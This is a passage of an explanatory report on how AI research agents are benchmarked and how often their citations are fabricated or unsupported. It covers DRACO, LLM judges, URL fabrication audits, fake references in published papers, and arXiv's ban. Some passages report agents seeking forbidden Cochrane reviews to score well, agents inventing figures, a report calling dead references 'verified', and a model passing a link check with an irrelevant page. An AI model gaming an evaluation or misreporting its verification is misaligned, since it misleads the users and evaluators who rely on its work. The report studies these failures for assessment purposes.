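*DRACO* (2026), from the AI search company Perplexity, works this way. It has 100 tasks in ten domains, including medicine, law, finance and academic research. Perplexity took questions that people had asked its own research agent in September and October 2025, and chose difficult ones by looking for signs that the user was dissatisfied. A language model removed personal details and made the questions more specific. Twenty-six specialists, including doctors and lawyers, used a language model to help develop the rubrics, which have about 39 criteria per task.

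Perplexity's own agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, came first with 70.5%. The same model with ordinary search and coding tools scored 59.8%, Google's research agent scored 59.0%, and OpenAI's, running on o3, scored 52.1%. Perplexity's agent scored much higher for presentation (90.3%) than for factual accuracy (67.9%), breadth and depth (66.0%), or citation quality (64.6%).

Nearly every accuracy criterion is a fact that the report should state, so leaving the fact out lowers the score as much as getting it wrong. A false statement that no criterion anticipates may not lower the score at all. The 67.9% therefore doesn't mean that a third of the statements were false. The scores also depend on how the criteria are weighted. If every criterion counts equally, the winner meets 75.1% of the citation criteria and 66.4% of the factual accuracy criteria, and accuracy becomes its weakest area.

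Perplexity ran the evaluation that its own product won, which is a reason for caution, although some of its choices worked against that product. It started from questions that its agent had handled badly, and it sent a task back for revision whenever the agent scored above 90%, which happened to about 45% of tasks. But it also made the questions more specific in ways that it knew were associated with success on its own system, and it chose the main judge through an internal study. An independent group would have to run the same products on its own tasks to settle whether the lead is real.

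### What changes with the judge

In *DRACO*, three models graded the same reports against the same rubrics, which is a useful check on LLM judges. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent, on Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.5 | 70.5 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity's agent, on Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 43.3 |
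| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 70.1 | 59.8 | 42.7 |
| Google's agent | 61.4 | 59.0 | 37.8 |
| OpenAI's agent, on o3 | 49.4 | 52.1 | 31.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 58.7 | 46.7 | 31.9 |
| OpenAI's agent, on o4-mini | 41.7 | 41.9 | 25.3 |

The best system gets half the marks from one judge and three quarters from another, so a score like 70.5% cannot be interpreted without knowing which judge gave it. The main results have a margin of about 0.3 points, based on how much the scores varied when one judge graded the same reports five times. That margin does not include how much the scores would change with a different judge or another 100 tasks.

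The order of the systems is more reliable than their scores. All three judges ranked the same four systems highest, in the same order, but they disagreed on lower-ranked systems. Gemini 3 Pro scored OpenAI's o3 agent 5.4 points above Claude Opus 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the agent 9.3 points below. Sonnet may have favoured text from its own family of models, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, also scored Claude Opus 4.5 slightly above OpenAI's agent.

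LLM judges can agree with one another and still disagree with experts. Zhao and colleagues compared rankings from existing LLM judges with those from their 105 researchers and found agreement of about 0.47, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The judges were weakest on structure and research suggestions, which are also where the AI drafts fell well short of the human ones, so an LLM judge may miss the faults that experts mind most. When Zhao and colleagues gave a judge examples of expert decisions on similar topics, agreement rose to about 0.78, close to the agreement among the experts. Those examples came from experts in AI research, and the figure may not carry over to medicine or education.

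A comparison with an expert review can also fail because the AI tool finds the review or its data. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) describes a benchmark of about 9,100 questions that compares AI answers with the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. The logs recorded agents looking for the Cochrane reviews themselves, although their instructions forbade it. Al Kalbani and colleagues similarly had to discard a NotebookLM search because it had used the public dataset behind the published review. Finding an existing expert review is often the best thing a tool can do for its user, but a high score obtained that way is not evidence that the tool can synthesise studies nobody has reviewed yet.

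## How often do the tools cite works that do not exist?

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fabricated 78% to 90% of its citations when it answered from memory in the OpenScholar tests, according to Nature Asia (2026). Turner (2026), a data scientist, notes that the questions required recent literature, where a model without a search tool is weakest.

Without retrieval, a model's chance of producing a real reference depends largely on how often the paper appeared in its training data. A famous paper appears in thousands of reference lists with the same title and authors, so the model's most likely continuation is usually the correct one. The training data contains few references to an obscure or recent paper, if any, so the model is more likely to invent one.

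*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rate of fabrication depends on the topic. GPT-4o wrote six short literature reviews on three mental disorders and fabricated 35 of the 176 references (19.9%). The rate was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder.

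The same model can therefore fabricate 6% of its references on one subject and most of them on another. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) found that GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%, on 42 topics from many disciplines. GPT-4o, a newer model, had a much higher rate in the OpenScholar study, probably because the questions were harder and not because the models had got worse.

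### What retrieval can prevent

Retrieval gives the model real papers to cite but doesn't stop it from adding references of its own. Developers can prevent this with ordinary code. In one method, described by Aaron Tay (2026) of the Singapore Management University library, the software labels each retrieved paper (R1, R2 and so on), and the model cites the labels. A script then checks every label in the draft against the list of retrieved papers. If a label isn't on the list, the model has to write the answer again. Otherwise the script fills in the authors, titles and links, so the model never writes out a reference and can't make one up.

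Tay tested 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that appear to work in a similar way. An automatic checker matched 93 to real works, though 14 of those had small errors such as a wrong year. It flagged the other seven as suspicious, but Tay traced each one to a real work. The test was informal, and finding no fabrications in 100 references is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 3%. The result agrees with the 2024 tests of Elicit and SciSpace that Tay reviews.

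General-purpose chatbots have done much worse. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT fabricated 70% of its citations and Perplexity 3%, while OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, fabricated none. The article came out in October 2026, but librarians ran the searches in August and September 2024, so the figures describe tools that are now two years old.

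The first deep-research agents varied just as widely. *Deep Research Agents* (Wong, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test in which Keplinger and colleagues had five agents write a review of dermatology literature, and gives figures for three of them. About 95% of the citations from OpenAI's agent were identifiable, but 47% to 50% of those from Google's (running on Gemini 2.5 Pro) and Perplexity's had fake authors or titles. Those could include real papers cited with an invented author, so the share of works that don't exist may be somewhat lower.

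Wong and colleagues write that the latest models have "largely solved" blatant fabrication of references. They give no rate to support this, but they checked one report from OpenAI's agent and found no fabricated references in it.

### Did the page ever exist?

Agents that search the open web cite web addresses, which software can check in bulk. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) did this for two sets of answers in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. The first set came from DeepResearch Bench, which has 100 tasks in Chinese and English. They report 53,090 addresses for this set, but the ten systems in their results account for only 23,269. The rest presumably came from the 13 systems they excluded, some because the data looked unreliable. The second set had 168,021 addresses from three newer models' answers to questions written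 by experts in 32 fields.

Their software first requested each page. If the site returned an error or didn't respond, they classed the address as non-resolving, unless the site was refusing automated visitors, as many publishers' sites do. They then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy from any date, the page had once existed and the link was dead. If it had no copy, they concluded that the model had probably invented the address. The table gives the results for the first set.

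| System | Addresses | Dead | Probably invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's agent, on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,309 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 0.8% | 4.6% |
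| OpenAI's agent | 4,121 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 4.8% | 3.0% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep-research agents invent web addresses more often than models that search once before answering, with pooled rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. But Google's agent supplied 73% of the agents' addresses, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with ordinary search. Two agents with such different results provide little basis for a claim about agents in general.

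Google's agent cited about 113 web addresses per report, of which about 15 were probably invented. OpenAI's cited about 41, of which one or two were probably invented. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend patterns from several retrieved pages into a plausible new address, and that OpenAI may restrict its agent to pages it has opened. They couldn't check either idea because the companies don't disclose how the agents work.

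The four GPT models with ordinary search had no dead links. A search engine's index always contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that copies its links from search results should cite a few of them. The absence of dead links suggests that these models wrote some addresses from memory, although the samples were small.

In the second set of answers, the share of links that did not resolve ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. GPT-5.1 had 7.1% in healthcare and medicine, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 5.3%. These figures include both dead and invented links, so they are not fabrication rates. Most of the failures may well be dead links, because the researchers took the addresses from the companies' records of search results, not from the text of the answers.

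### Gaps in the archive

The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, which should push the estimated rates up. If a real page disappears before the archive saves it, the test counts its address as invented. Rao and colleagues, however, give the archive's gaps as one reason for describing their rates as lower bounds.

The size of this error depends on how many dead links a system has. Suppose the archive saved 80% of the real pages that later disappeared. OpenAI's agent had 6.6% dead links, so about 8.3% of its addresses (6.6 / 0.8) would be real pages that had disappeared. Since 10.1% of its addresses did not resolve, only about 1.8% would be invented, roughly half the published rate of 3.5%. If the archive saved only 65%, lost pages could account for every address from OpenAI's agent that did not resolve. Google's agent would still have an invention rate of about 12% in the first case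 and 10.5% in the second. Its high rate is therefore reliable evidence of fabrication, while OpenAI's might consist largely of lost pages.

Other errors push the estimate down. The archive sometimes holds an error page for an address that never had any content, and the test counts that address as dead rather than invented. Some sites redirect any unknown address to a working page, so the test can count an invented link there as live. Sites that refuse automated visitors probably account for very few invented links, because 99.7% of a sample of those pages existed when Rao and colleagues opened them in a real browser. They did not measure how much of the web the archive misses, so the net effect of these errors is unknown.

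### A tool that checks the links

Rao and colleagues also built urlhealth, a short program that runs much the same test and sorts addresses into live, dead, likely invented and unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool, so that each could check its links and replace the bad ones before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of links that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

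The more detailed results list 1.8% of GPT-5.1's addresses as likely invented and another 0.6% as dead. Together they make 2.4%, well above the 0.6% in the main result. The detailed figures cover every address the model proposed, perhaps including some it later dropped, which might explain the difference.

The program also couldn't classify 10% of Gemini's addresses and about 20% of those from the other two models. In a sample of unclassified addresses from the earlier answers, 11% were dead. If the same holds here, another one or two of every hundred addresses are dead, but the 83-line program would still have made a large improvement.

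The model also has to act on the result. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept producing addresses the program had already rejected, in one case through 14 rounds of correction. In the end, 7.5% of its links were still bad. Even a capable model can pass the program's check by replacing an invented link with an irrelevant page that loads.

### Fabricated citations in published papers

Authors who use these tools sometimes publish references that the tools made up. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in medicine at Columbia University, told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that he had nearly done so himself. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references because he knew about the risk, but he missed a false one that the chatbot had added. A journal editor noticed it.

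Two audits published in May 2026 reached very different totals for fabricated citations. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 of them. Topaz and colleagues, in a letter to The Lancet, identified 4,046 in papers from January 2023 to February 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. They looked up each title in two large indexes, filtered out non-academic sources such as news articles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest. Even before ChatGPT, some references to real works failed this search because the title contained an error or the work was obscure. The researchers therefore subtracted the pre-2023 failure rate from later rates and attributed the difference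 to language models.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The data ended that month, so the total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to December. It also assumes that real references were no harder to find in 2025 than in 2022. The link to language models is plausible because excess rates were higher in fields and papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing, but this correlation does not prove that the models caused the excess.

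The Lancet audit covered 2.47 million papers in PubMed Central. It checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the US medical database assigns to each article, and left out the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). The researchers counted a reference as fabricated if its title was not in any of the databases they searched. One in 2,828 papers had at least one such reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

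The first audit covers more servers, but that can't explain the whole gap, because the two audits also report different rates for PubMed Central. In late 2025, the Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Those papers had about 39 checked references each, so roughly 0.013% of references were fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimate of 0.27% is about 20 times as high.

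The gap most likely exists because the Lancet audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a fabricated reference would normally have none, or one that belongs to another article. The audit therefore left out the references most likely to be fake. Papers in the audit had about 12 excluded references each, and only about 1% of these would need to be fabricated to close the gap. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers also estimated how often a flagged reference was really fabricated, but not how many fabricated references they missed.

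The Lancet figure is best treated as a minimum. The larger estimate is probably closer to the true scale of the problem, but it depends on the baseline and doesn't identify which references are fake. Even by that estimate, about one arXiv reference in 250 is fabricated, far below the rates in the tools' own output, presumably because many authors use no AI for their references or remove the false ones before they submit.

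AI researchers make the same mistake. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated citations at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of the results, the share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year.

Some references in such counts are only partly invented. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes a study of 100 suspect citations at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, in which 66% were entirely fabricated and most of the others were real references with some details altered.

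### How false references reach the tools

Once a paper with a false reference is online, people and programs can copy the reference. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that papers cite but that don't seem to exist. Topaz says that other papers have already cited some of the fabricated references he found, and that some appear in systematic reviews.

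This weakens the safeguard in academic search tools. The script that Tay describes confirms only that a cited paper was among those the tool retrieved. If the tool's index contains a record of a non-existent paper, the script will accept a citation to that paper. Both audits have a similar weakness because they accept evidence from Google Scholar that a work exists, so they can count a false reference as real if enough authors have copied it.

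A false reference can also reach a report without entering any index. Suppose a real review article states that a treatment works and cites a trial that never took place. A synthesis tool can retrieve the passage, repeat the claim, and cite the review. Because the review exists and contains the claim, neither a link checker nor a comparison with the review would reveal the error. To find it, the reader would have to look up the trial.

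Review articles are an obvious source for a tool that summarises a field. Topaz told National Business Daily that reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. But reviews have longer reference lists, so each reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated. When the audit took place, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers, so readers had little warning.

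Zhao, Wang and colleagues also describe how false references could spread through training. Developers train language models on the same open-access papers, so a future model could learn a false reference as if it were real and reproduce it from memory. The researchers did not measure how often this happens, or how often synthesis tools repeat false references from papers they retrieve.

### arXiv's one-year ban

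Before 2026, moderation and peer review stopped few of these references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found a fabrication rate of 2.2% by August 2025, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators thus rejected some of the worst cases, but the researchers estimate that 78.8% of fabricated citations still got through. They also tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references and found that the published journal versions kept 85.3% of those references.

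In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the one-year ban for unchecked AI output. He reasoned that if the authors clearly didn't check what the model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (FlowingData, 2026). Fabricated references and chatbot comments left in the text both count as evidence that the authors didn't check. Authors may still use AI tools, but they are responsible for everything they submit.

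According to Tay, an author who returns after the ban must first get each new paper accepted at a peer-reviewed venue. But arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier in July that this condition applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and that arXiv typically lifts it after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints, and it usually holds all co-authors responsible.

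Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* gives the case against the ban in its title. The audit data give some support to the claim that the ban is unenforceable. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of arXiv papers in which at least half the references were untraceable rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share in which up to a tenth were untraceable rose by 3.6 points. Moderators can easily make a case against a paper full of false references, but one untraceable title in a list of 40 could be a fabrication, a typing error or an obscure book, and someone has to find out which before arXiv can punish anyone.

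The threat may still persuade authors to check their references, but the audit's data end before the ban began, so they can't show whether it has. Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals check references automatically at submission, which would catch many false ones before publication without anyone having to prove misconduct. Sigurðsson says the tools exist for arXiv, but they take a lot of work to test and deploy, and they soon go out of date as AI systems change and authors adapt.

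## When the cited source exists, does it support the claim?

An automatic reference check confirms only that a cited work exists. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gives an example of a wrong citation that would pass such a check. An AI agent, asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, wrote that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had remained at about 91% and cited an article by its PubMed number. The article is real, but it is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right and the agent named the correct trial in its text, so only the citation was wrong.

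Jeong gave three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) ten biomedical search tools and many unsolved research questions, so the models had no answer key to copy. Only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations pointed to a record that didn't exist. An LLM judge then compared 4,649 of the real citations with the models' claims and found that 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. With about 740 citations to the wrong paper and 35 fabricated ones, a check for fabrication would have caught fewer than one in twenty of the bad citations.

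### A working link to a relevant page

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm PwC tested how far a reader can trust a citation that looks right. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. Their software split each report into sentences, matched the sentences to citations, and downloaded the cited pages. Each citation went through three tests. The link test checks whether the page opens. An LLM judge decides whether the page is about the same subject as the sentence (the topic test) and whether it supports the sentence's facts, numbers and dates (the fact check). The table gives the share of citations that passed each test.

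| Model | Link opens | Topic matches | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
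| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Of 100 citations from GPT-5.4, all 100 open, 94 lead to a page on the right topic, and 48 support the claim. Of 100 from Claude Opus 4.5, 99 open, 96 are on topic, and 77 support the claim. Someone who only glances at each linked page could miss this difference in reliability. They would accept about 46 GPT-5.4 citations that fail the fact check, compared with 19 from Claude Opus 4.5.

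Newer models sometimes scored lower on the fact check. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 23 points higher than its successor, Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.4. The test predates GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

The results may also rest on fewer than the 130 questions that Onweller and colleagues report using. Some of their percentages for how often a model produced a cited report, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30. The three open models at the bottom of the topic column (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions, so their scores are the least certain.

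### What happens when the agent searches more

Onweller and colleagues suspected that models attribute facts to the wrong pages more often as the number of pages grows. To test this, they limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls (single commands, such as searches). The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
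|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell from 79% at the lowest limit to 17% at the highest for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, at least 92% of the citations led to a page on the right topic, so the models found relevant pages but attributed claims to them that the pages didn't support. This fits what Hirsch and colleagues found inside AI-Q, which made far more mistakes when it combined documents than when it handled one at a time.

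Overload is one possible explanation, but the reports may also have differed in how specific their claims were. An agent that can make only two calls has little material and may stick to facts that a page states prominently. With 150 calls, it can write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support. The experiment did not hold the reports' length or detail constant, so it can't separate the two explanations.

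The samples also seem to have been small. At a limit of 50 calls, Claude Opus 4.6's topic and fact-check scores were 98.0% and 61.2%, which match 48 and 30 out of 49 citations. With so few citations, chance alone could shift the fact-check score by about 14 points in either direction. GPT-5.4's score fell too far for chance to explain, but the exact size of Claude Opus 4.6's fall is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower in the main test (54.2%) than at any limit in this experiment, while GPT-5.4 scored higher in the main test (47.7%) than at any limit except two calls, so something other than search depth also affects the scores.

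If the education adviser's agent opened only two pages, its citations might well be accurate, but it would miss most of the twelve watermark studies. So the result doesn't mean that people should ask their agents to search less.

### Why the rates differ so much

Earlier tests reported much better citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that 78% to 90% of the citations from four commercial research agents supported their claims. Among models with ordinary search, the rate ranged from 39% for one of Perplexity's models to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from the phone maker Oppo, reran this citation test with longer instructions for the agents, in a version called FINDER. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public search and research tools as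 they stood on 27 August 2025. The table compares what each test counts as an error.

| Test | Systems | A citation fails if | Citations that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Four research agents | The page does not support the statement linked to it | 78–90% |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | OpenAI's and Google's agents | Same rule, with longer and stricter tasks | 57–66% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Five research agents | The page does not support the statement (unreadable pages left out) | 50–79% |
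| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models with search | The page does not clearly support the sentence, or an uncited sentence before it | 39–77% |
| Jeong | Three open models | The abstract does not support even part of the claim | 84% |

Onweller and colleagues report far lower rates than DeepResearch Bench, even though they took some of their questions from it and tested models that were about a year newer. Several of the PwC rules lower the rate, so the difference doesn't show that models got worse in that year.

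The rule with the largest potential effect is that the PwC software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose the adviser's report contains this passage, followed by a link to one of the rewriting studies: "Many schools are interested in watermarks. They cost little to run. Rewriting cuts detection to 30%." The study contains only the last fact. The software pairs all three sentences with the study and records one success and two failures, although the link is correct for the sentence it follows. Du and colleagues instead use a language model to pick out each statement that belongs to a link, and here it could reasonably pick only the last.

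The PwC software also checks a sentence against each of its sources separately. If a sentence gives the results of both the light-editing and rewriting studies and links to each, both links can fail because neither page contains all the results. The fact check gives no credit when the judge is uncertain, so a page that is hard to interpret counts the same as one that contradicts the claim. One rule is more lenient, because a page can pass by being "consistent" with a claim without stating it.

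In the topic test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or about 800 words, which might cover the abstract and part of the introduction of a research paper. Onweller and colleagues mention no such limit for the fact check. If the limit applied there too, the judge would have treated any result from the body of a long paper as missing, and the true support rates would be considerably higher.

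They calibrated the fact-check judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They don't report which model it was or how often the reviewers agreed with it, so its error rate is unknown. The PwC figures are therefore weaker evidence of any model's exact rate of support than of the overall pattern, which is that citations support their claims far less often than they have working links or match the topic.

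### Partial support and harder questions

Most disputes about a citation are about how far the paper supports the claim. Jeong's judge rated 46.7% of the citations as partly supporting the claim, according to the table of results (the text gives 28.1%). Only 37.4% had full support. If partial support counts as a failure, the share of bad citations rises from 15.9% to 62.6%.

The 15.9% figure is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.7 judged that 10.6% of the citations pointed to the wrong paper, and a small check by people without medical expertise also flagged fewer than the main judge had. Both judging models saw only titles and abstracts, which leave out many details, and this may be why so many citations had only partial support. Relying on abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated the wrong-paper rate, since a check of 149 citations against the full text gave 16.1%. The rate also ranged from 13.1%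 for DeepSeek-V4 to 56.7% for GLM-5.1, though the latter is based on only 97 citations.

Harder tasks lower the rate too. For FINDER, seven experts added requirements for length, scope and format to the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. The support rate fell from 78.0% on the original tasks to 66.0% for OpenAI's agent, and from 81.4% to 57.1% for Google's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the new instructions require denser reasoning and stricter evidence. That is plausible, but the companies may also have changed their agents between the two tests.

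In the same comparison, the share of citations that were supported falls from 90.2% to 5.3% for Perplexity's agent, which is probably a measurement fault. FINDER also lists 29 supported citations per report for the agent. If those were 5.3% of the total, the average report would have about 550 citations, while the original test implies about 35.

A long report can also contain many unsupported citations despite a high support rate. In DeepResearch Bench, Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, and its support rate of 81.4% implies about 25 unsupported ones. Perplexity's agent averaged 31 supported citations, and its support rate implies three or four unsupported ones. Although the two rates differ by only nine points, a reader of the Google report would have about seven times as many unsupported citations to find.

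### Statements without citations and one-sided answers

All these rates leave out most statements without a citation, and a report can contain many of them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues therefore compared every statement in an answer with every source the tool listed, whether or not the statement cited it. They used 303 questions and had GPT-5 make about 80,000 comparisons. The table gives three of their measures. The middle column covers only statements that help answer the question, and the last covers only questions about public debates.

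| System | Citations that support the statement | Statements that no listed source supports | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent, on GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| You.com's agent | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity's agent | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Google's agent | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

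Nearly three quarters of the citations from You.com's agent supported the claims they were attached to, but a similar share of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. A reader who checked ten of its links might therefore trust the answer without realizing that most of it was unsupported.

Some of these numbers may be unreliable. Perplexity's agent averaged 30 statements and about six citations per answer. At an accuracy rate of 58%, three or four of those citations would be accurate. Yet the middle column implies that only about one answer in six contained a relevant statement with support. Both can be true only if almost all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, which seems unlikely. The abstract of *DeepTRACE* for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy. The low end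 probably comes from the text, which gives 40.3% for Google's agent, while the table of results gives 50.3%. GPT-5 with ordinary search falls below the range. In 100 checks, the judge's decisions on support correlated only moderately (0.62) with those of human annotators.

The one-sidedness figures come from 168 questions on contested subjects, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counts as one-sided if it lacks either a statement for the position in the question or one against it. The research agents gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the questions. The wording invites such answers, since someone who asks why something can't work is asking only for reasons against it. But when the researchers reversed a question's framing, OpenAI's agent gave one-sided answers to both versions.

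A citation check can't detect that an answer is one-sided. If the adviser asked why watermarks fail in schools and a colleague asked why they succeed, they could get opposite conclusions, each with correct citations. However, no more than 20% of any agent's answers were both one-sided and written with the highest level of confidence.

### Details that no source contains

Like Yu and colleagues, who counted synthesis hallucinations, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that agents often fill gaps with invented material. They sorted the failures in about 1,000 reports into 14 types. The most common, at 19% of all failures, was "strategic content fabrication", meaning professional-sounding terms, methods or references that nothing supports. This type includes all such content, whatever the cause, although its name suggests an intention to deceive.

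The 19% is a share of failures, not of reports or claims, and the study's percentages don't show how many failures a typical report had. The next most common type of failure, at 16%, was not gathering enough information, and the two types tended to occur together. Reports with both may therefore contain invented details where the search returned too little.

The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes two cases from the study. One report stated that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years, although no such data is public. Another described all 24 of its references as verified, but several links were dead and others led to reviews instead of the original research. Precise figures and claims of verification usually make a report more convincing, but these were unsupported.

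### Supported by the source, or true?

A source can support a false claim, because the source itself may be wrong. If one of the rewriting studies had misprinted its detection rate as 80%, a report that copied the number would pass every test described so far. A true claim can also fail these tests, as the vaccine example shows. The support rate therefore measures how often cited sources support the report's claims, not how many of those claims are true.

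*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured truth more directly. It collected 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems, mostly in August and September 2025. A checking agent running on GPT-5 mini extracted the testable statements, cited or not, and searched the web for evidence on each. It marked a statement right if the evidence agreed, wrong if the evidence contradicted it, and unknown if there was too little evidence to decide.

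The share of statements that were right ranged from 59% for Perplexity to 82% for Manus, a general-purpose agent. Between 4% and 15% were wrong, and the remaining 14% to 29% or so were unknown. An average report from OpenAI's agent had 46 testable statements, of which 35 were right, three wrong and eight unknown. Google's had 87, with 67 right, four wrong and 16 unknown.

These results suggest that when half of a model's citations fail a strict support test, far fewer than half of its claims are false. Many of the failures are probably true statements with the wrong link, or with a detail that the cited page leaves out. But the unknown statements may still be false. They would probably include the fund's 30.2% return, since no public evidence could confirm or contradict it.

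Perplexity's agent had the best citations of the four agents in DeepResearch Bench but the lowest share of correct statements among the nine systems here. The questions were different, and Perplexity may have updated the agent between the tests. Both results can still be correct, because Du and colleagues checked only statements with links, while Wang and colleagues also checked statements without links. An agent that cites sources mainly for its safest claims would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

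Even when a claim is true, a bad citation means the adviser can't confirm it from the page she has. If she copies the reference into her briefing, her minister's critics can point out that the source doesn't contain the claim.

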